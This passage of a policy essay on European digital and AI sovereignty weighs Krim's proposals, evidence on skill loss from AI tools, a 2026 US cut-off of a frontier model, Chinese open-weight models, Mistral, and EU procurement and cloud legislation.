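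Those striking results are mostly about people who were using the tool at the time. A fourth session tested for lasting effects by having nine people who had used ChatGPT write without it. Their brain activity was weaker than that of people who had worked unaided throughout, but the unaided group had also had three sessions of practice at exactly that task. Nine people are too few to show that an area of the brain has become hard to use again, so "cognitive debt", the paper's term, describes a possible effect rather than one the data established.

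Evidence on skill itself is more persuasive. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study for Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete a task with a programming library they didn't know. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% in a quiz afterwards, while those who wrote the code by hand averaged 67%. The assistant did not save them significant time. Participants who asked it to explain things learned about as much as those without it, and those who handed over the work did worst. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it had no obvious interest in finding this.

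*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk, Kitala and colleagues, 2025) examined whether experienced doctors lost a skill they already had. Four Polish centres had introduced a system that points out possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. In examinations done without the system, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time in the three months before the centres adopted it and 22.4% in the three months after. The study covered 1,443 patients but was not a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. The system recognises images and does not generate text, but users of either kind of system could get into the habit of waiting to be prompted.

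Institutions can also lose skills. Krim thinks this happened to French ministries when they outsourced their programming. Similarly, an administration that lets a model draft its legal analyses for ten years could have nobody left who can draft one or tell whether the model's draft is any good.

None of the experiments depends on the supplier's nationality. Doctors who switched from an American system to a French one would presumably still find fewer growths on their own. American control adds the risk that a foreign government orders the tool withdrawn after its users have lost the skill. The nineteen days without Fable 5 could not test that risk, because the model had been on sale for only a few days, too short a time for anyone to lose professional skills.

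Memory may tie users to a particular supplier more directly. *The Memory Wars* describes an assistant that has built up a long history with its user, understands shorter requests and becomes the user's preferred choice for complex work. A competitor with an equally good model starts without that history. For a company, the history could include years of drafts, corrections and decisions held on an American provider's machines. Letting users take the record with them would solve much of that problem, but an employee who has stopped practising a skill would still have to learn it again.

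## What Krim wants European states to do, and the rival strategies

Krim gave the French state some of his most specific advice more than ten years ago, when he recommended a chief technology officer and a visa for digital talent. His recent proposals are broader. In the titles and subtitles of Cybernetica, he presents them as aims, gives no costs, and mostly doesn't say who should carry them out.

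On 1 June 2026 Krim suggested a minimum strategy of sovereignty, cybersecurity and cognitive autonomy. The presidential candidates would have to adopt it, and the winner would have to fund it. A short list is easier to protect from budget cuts than a long one, but these aims can conflict. A ministry that wants the best available defence against hackers might ask for Claude Mythos 5, but the US government has a say in who gets that model. An education minister could pursue cognitive autonomy by giving every pupil a French AI assistant, or by keeping assistants out of the classroom. Krim would have to make both choices before his list could become a policy.

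### A national cyberdefence plan

Krim has taken cybersecurity further than the other two aims. On 24 August, after intrusions at the tax administration and the education ministry, he called for a cyberdefence plan for France. The tax intruders reportedly took about 678,000 records, including names, incomes and withholding rates. Krim had written on 16 August that France in 2026 was at the level of Bulgaria in 2019. That year a hacker stole data on about five million people from the revenue agency of Bulgaria, a country of seven million. The French theft was much smaller, so he was presumably comparing the quality of the defences.

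France already has an agency for this work, ANSSI, created in 2009. At an Assemblée nationale hearing, the chair said it is sometimes called France's "cyber firefighter". A new plan could give ANSSI more staff, let it order ministries to repair known weaknesses, or pay for the repairs. In his subtitle, Krim does not specify what the plan would include or how much it would cost. By comparison, the cybersecurity plan that President Macron announced in 2021, after attacks on two hospitals, came to €1 billion, including €720 million of public money.

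The intrusions are better evidence for spending on security than for sovereignty. SKEMA Publika's *Souveraineté technologique et cyber* (2026), from a French business school's think tank, describes cybersecurity as the invisible heart of Europe's dependence, because the European economy runs on infrastructure whose underlying technology it only partly controls. That control affects who can inspect and repair the machines. But thieves also break into systems that a state owns outright, and moving a badly defended database from an American cloud to a French one would not fix its defences.

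### Consumer products and infrastructure

At the Adopt AI Summit in Paris in 2025, Krim discussed reclaiming the "consumer layer" and building infrastructure that Europe controls. The consumer layer consists of products people open every day, such as a search page or an AI assistant. A company that owns an assistant can change the model it runs on, so a European company with its own assistant could have replaced Fable 5 with another model in June and kept its users and their history.

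Entrepreneurs and investors would do most of this work, including Krim, whose design lab makes products of this kind. It is unclear how a European assistant would win users from ChatGPT, or whether the state should help it.

The infrastructure would cost far more. Air Street Press's *Europe cannot rent its way to AI sovereignty*, an investor's essay on the June order, says xAI's Colossus site in Memphis has more than half a million GPUs and nothing in Europe comes near that scale. At roughly $30,000 each, half a million chips would cost about $15 billion, excluding buildings and electricity.

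### China as a teacher and as a supplier

On 22 June, ten days after the order, Krim published "L'espace latent du milieu". The title combines the Middle Kingdom with "latent space", the mathematical space in which a model represents what it has learned. He wrote that we know almost nothing about the Chinese AI ecosystem and can probably learn quite a few things from it. On 19 July, after the Beijing company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, he wrote that China had forced its way into frontier AI, that everything needed rethinking and that Europe was not ready. A week later he asked whether China was building an AI closer to the one science fiction had imagined.

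Moonshot's example should encourage European developers, who, like Chinese labs, are short of compute. The company had roughly 300 employees, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, and only days before the model's release a research firm had written that Chinese labs had too little compute to reach the frontier. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Chinese developers work around that shortage with their own hardware, open models and data. However, Chinese companies also have a huge home market in which OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services. To copy that advantage, a European government would have to shut out products its own companies use every day.

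China can also be a supplier. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so its trained parameters are published and others can run it on their own machines. In July, assessments of its quality differed. It beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding, which produces what a website's visitors see. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) concluded that America's commanding lead was gone. Analysts told the *South China Morning Post* that the gap was down to weeks, as Shen reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. The Decoder more cautiously ranked Kimi K3 level with Claude Opus 4.8 but below Fable 5.

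All of this can be true if K3 was very strong at one kind of task and a little behind in general. Both sides have since released better models. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are still Chinese and are some months behind the best American ones.

When Europeans lost access to Fable 5, they fell back on Opus 4.8. A month later they could download a model about as good as Opus 4.8, and once they had it, no government could take it away. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes Chinese models as a supply that American export controls cannot reach.

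Running a model like K3 takes a lot of hardware. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to four bits each. That is enough to fill the memory of eighteen Nvidia H100 chips, and answering queries requires more. A European company that hosts K3 therefore still depends on Nvidia, even though it no longer needs Anthropic.

Several European writers think replacing American models with Chinese ones is a bad exchange. The Air Street essay calls dependence on Chinese models "thornier" than dependence on American ones, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that adopting them uncritically only substitutes one dependency for another. It adds that users can easily strip out an open model's safeguards and that nobody can recall the model after release. This means Washington cannot take the model away from European users,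 but the developer cannot withdraw a dangerous version either.

There is also no guarantee that the next version of an open model will be open. Kilo's *Europe Needs An AI Strategy* reports that Alibaba released Qwen 3.7 Max in May 2026 without its weights, that Meta had ended its open Llama line a month earlier, and that Beijing was discussing limits on open models. Kilo sells a coding tool and has a commercial interest in the subject, but its claims about Alibaba and Meta are easy to check.

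Chinese open weights seem to reduce dependence only in the short term. They are a good defence against suddenly losing access to American models, but a poor foundation for the next ten years, because users would depend on Chinese companies, and on Beijing, to keep publishing them. A ministry would also have to test the model for hidden flaws and political bias, which is difficult with a system of that size.

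### A European model that need not be the best

The Air Street essay makes the strongest case for a European alternative. It accepts that Europe cannot match American spending, but argues that a country needs a credible model on its own soil, good enough that being cut off from American models is "survivable rather than catastrophic". The country could then negotiate for the best American models with something to fall back on. The writer is a technology investor who could profit if governments took his advice, but the argument about bargaining does not depend on who makes it.

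The author also writes that AI systems are starting to improve themselves and that the gap grows with every month the leaders stay ahead, which weakens the argument that a good-enough model will do. If the gap does grow this way, a model that is good enough in 2026 may be nearly useless in 2030, and Europe would have to keep up with the frontier after all. K3 is evidence against this so far, since a small company with limited compute came close to the leaders. In cybersecurity, where an attacker may have the better model, even a few months' delay could be damaging.

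In *The Moonshot*, Leicht takes the pessimistic possibility seriously and sets out what a coalition of middle powers would need to build a frontier model. He thinks private capital markets in these countries are too shallow to fund one, so governments would have to pay for it, and none could afford it alone. He says readers can take the essay as a plan or as proof that the project would never work.

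A cheaper proposal in Lawfare borrows from nuclear deterrence theory. Some states could build a nuclear weapon quickly but choose not to. Europe could have a similar "AI latency", meaning the people, industry and institutions to produce a good-enough model quickly if it lost access to American ones. The plan includes using and training open-weight models, so it too depends on somebody continuing to publish them.

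Mistral is the obvious company to build a European model. Arthur Mensch and two other French researchers founded it in 2023, and in September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, mostly from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip machinery. ASML's chief executive has denied investing for the sake of sovereignty. By the Air Street essay's estimate, American technology giants spend $450 billion a year on AI infrastructure, so they spend more than Mistral raised every two days. The Centre for Future Generations judges that Mistral does not compete at the frontier.

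The National Assembly's inquiry into digital dependence heard Mensch in May 2026. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42*, the chair, Isabelle Rauch, told Mistral that many hopes rested on it. Szczepanski reported that Mensch thought Europe could still gain "leverage", but complained of weak investment, administrative obstacles, a lag in energy and a failure to use public procurement as an industrial weapon. Mistral would benefit if each of these problems were fixed, but the complaints about money and energy are hard to dispute given what its competitors spend.

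Rauch also described Mistral's model as open source, which is only partly right. Under the Ministère de l'économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025), the ministry and the state's digital directorate arranged a trial of Mistral Medium across ministries. Mistral had not published Medium's weights then. Relying on a French supplier under French law protected the state from an American order, but not from Mistral going bankrupt or being sold. Mistral also uses Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia is one of its shareholders.

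### Using AI well instead of building it

Another group of writers wants Europe to put most of its effort into applications. In a study for the French institute Ifri, Le Picard (2025) says American companies dominate everything from foundation models and cloud services to distribution and open source. He wants Europe to give up the "illusory" quest for total independence, draw on the big American companies' resources and strengthen its own capacity to innovate. A European start-up can know more than OpenAI about hospital scheduling or machine tools, and it can use that knowledge without billions of euros.

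Le Picard cites a potential value for generative AI of one and a half times France's GDP. That is close to $4.4 trillion a year, the upper end of the consultancy McKinsey's 2023 estimate for the whole world. Europe would presumably capture only part of that, though even a small part would be worth far more than Mistral.

Others reach a similar conclusion because of what the alternative would cost. CEPA, a Washington think tank, estimates that decoupling from American and Asian technology would cost €3 to €5 trillion. The French think tank Digital New Deal studied 25 national AI strategies and found most countries "structurally dependent" on a few suppliers of chips, cloud and models. It recommends managing that dependence, as Szczepanski reported in March 2026. But few people propose cutting every tie, and Krim's minimum strategy doesn't, so CEPA's figure is a stronger argument against full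 decoupling than against Krim.

Krim's 2023 criticism of La French Tech, that companies that grew on rented platforms passed much of their money on to the platforms' owners, is the best reply to the adoption strategy. The Air Street essay makes the same complaint about AI start-ups that put a thin product on top of an American model, because the supplier can start competing with them or its government can cut them off. As a partial remedy, the Oxford Internet Institute suggests buying for resilience and bargaining power as well as capability, and writing continued access into contracts. A contract can't override an export control, but it could oblige a supplier to hand over the customer's data and help with the move to another model.

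### Choosing which layers to control

In *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective* (2026), Anu Bradford, a law professor known for her work on the global reach of EU rules, looks for a middle way between the illusion of total sovereignty and resignation to being a vassal. Alemanno (2026), in *Digital Sovereignty Is About Power, Not Self-Sufficiency*, wants Europe to choose its dependencies, as Nocetti did in 2023, and also to shape their terms. With this approach, Europe could concentrate its money where a little control brings a lot of bargaining power.

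Supporters of this idea disagree about where Europe should focus. CEPA starts with lithography, the printing of circuits on chips, which is ASML's field. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and early adviser to Mistral, told the Assemblée nationale that falling behind in the cloud was probably one of Europe's biggest problems. Truth on the Market's *Bolted to the Floor, Not Written in the Clouds* recommends substantial computing capacity in Europe, so that American companies would come to need Europe as well.

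ASML looks like Europe's strongest source of leverage, but the company builds the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, so Washington could answer a European embargo with one of its own. Data centres provide less leverage while they run American models on American chips. If the aim is to limit damage, the cloud is probably the best place to start, since a cut-off there would do the most harm and European providers already exist.

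### Sovereignty inside an American alliance

On 11 July Krim published "How Washington imagines European digital sovereignty", a transcript, with his own analysis, of a conversation between Jacob Helberg and Sebastian Kurz at the Raise AI conference. Helberg is the US under secretary of state for economic affairs. In December 2025 he launched Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres. Kurz, a former Austrian chancellor, co-founded Dream, which sells cybersecurity to governments, so he has a stake in how they define sovereignty.

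The case for an alliance is that Europe would get the best models at once and save its money for other things. Europe has long had a similar arrangement in defence. *Échelle, vitesse et dépendance* (Buhler, 2026) compares its technological dependence, long "painless and consented", with its acceptance of American weapons. Europe has something to offer in return, including ASML's machines and a very large market. An agreement that named trusted countries in advance could have spared their users the June cut-off.

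The arrangement depends on Washington keeping its word, and there is evidence against relying on that. Velliet (2026), also for Ifri, describes an American campaign against European digital rules that has used embassy investigations, travel bans and threats of tariffs and export controls. An ally facing such threats might have to give up its own rules in exchange for access. Velliet concludes that Europe should speed up its work on sovereignty and on keeping digital services running.

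### Public purchasing and the EU package

European governments could also create demand for local suppliers by buying from them. Mensch wants this, and the Air Street essay asks governments to be AI's "most demanding early customer". Its example is the British financial regulator's sandbox, which has let start-ups test products under supervision since 2016. The essay credits the sandbox with helping to produce Revolut, Wise and Monzo, but all three companies existed before it opened, and the regulator was not buying anything from them.

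Government purchasing can probably create suppliers, but only if officials use the product. In 2008 NASA gave SpaceX, then close to failure, a $1.6 billion contract to carry cargo to the space station. NASA needed the flights and kept paying for them. In 2012 France instead put public money into two new cloud companies, Cloudwatt and Numergy. They never found enough customers, and neither lasted as an independent supplier. By late 2025 the French state had invested little in its two internal clouds, and ministries hardly shared them. The education ministry had also put performance before sovereignty when it chose a system for its staff data.

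The European Commission has tried to change these habits with the technological sovereignty package it presented on 3 June 2026, nine days before the order. The package combines draft laws and strategies on chips, AI, cloud and open-source software. Its central proposal, the Cloud and AI Development Act, would create four levels for judging how sovereign and secure an AI or cloud system is. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* describes the aim as ensuring that no supplier holds a "kill switch" over sensitive public work. A ministry that had to meet a high level would have a reason to consider alternatives to American cloud providers.

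Truth on the Market argues that the act would not have helped on 12 June. That seems right, since a rule about sensitive public systems would not have restored Fable 5 to a private company in Lyon or provided an equally good replacement. The act could still protect a hospital or a tax office from a later order. It would help Mistral only if governments spent heavily on the systems the act favours, and one country's purchases may be too small. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* considers an alternative to American and Chinese technology viable only if a coalition of countries agrees on standards and pools its purchasing power.

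Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in June that the EU would probably not take shares in AI developers, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026). Political support has grown since then. On 2 November Chancellor Friedrich Merz called digital sovereignty in AI "a truly existential question" for Germany, according to Stanciuc's *Chancellor Friedrich Merz says Germany and Europe must build their own AI* (2026).

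The European Parliament and the member states must still approve the draft laws. ICLE, the American think tank that publishes Truth on the Market, gave target dates of the second quarter of 2027 for the chips law and the fourth quarter for the cloud and AI act. France will have elected its next president by then.
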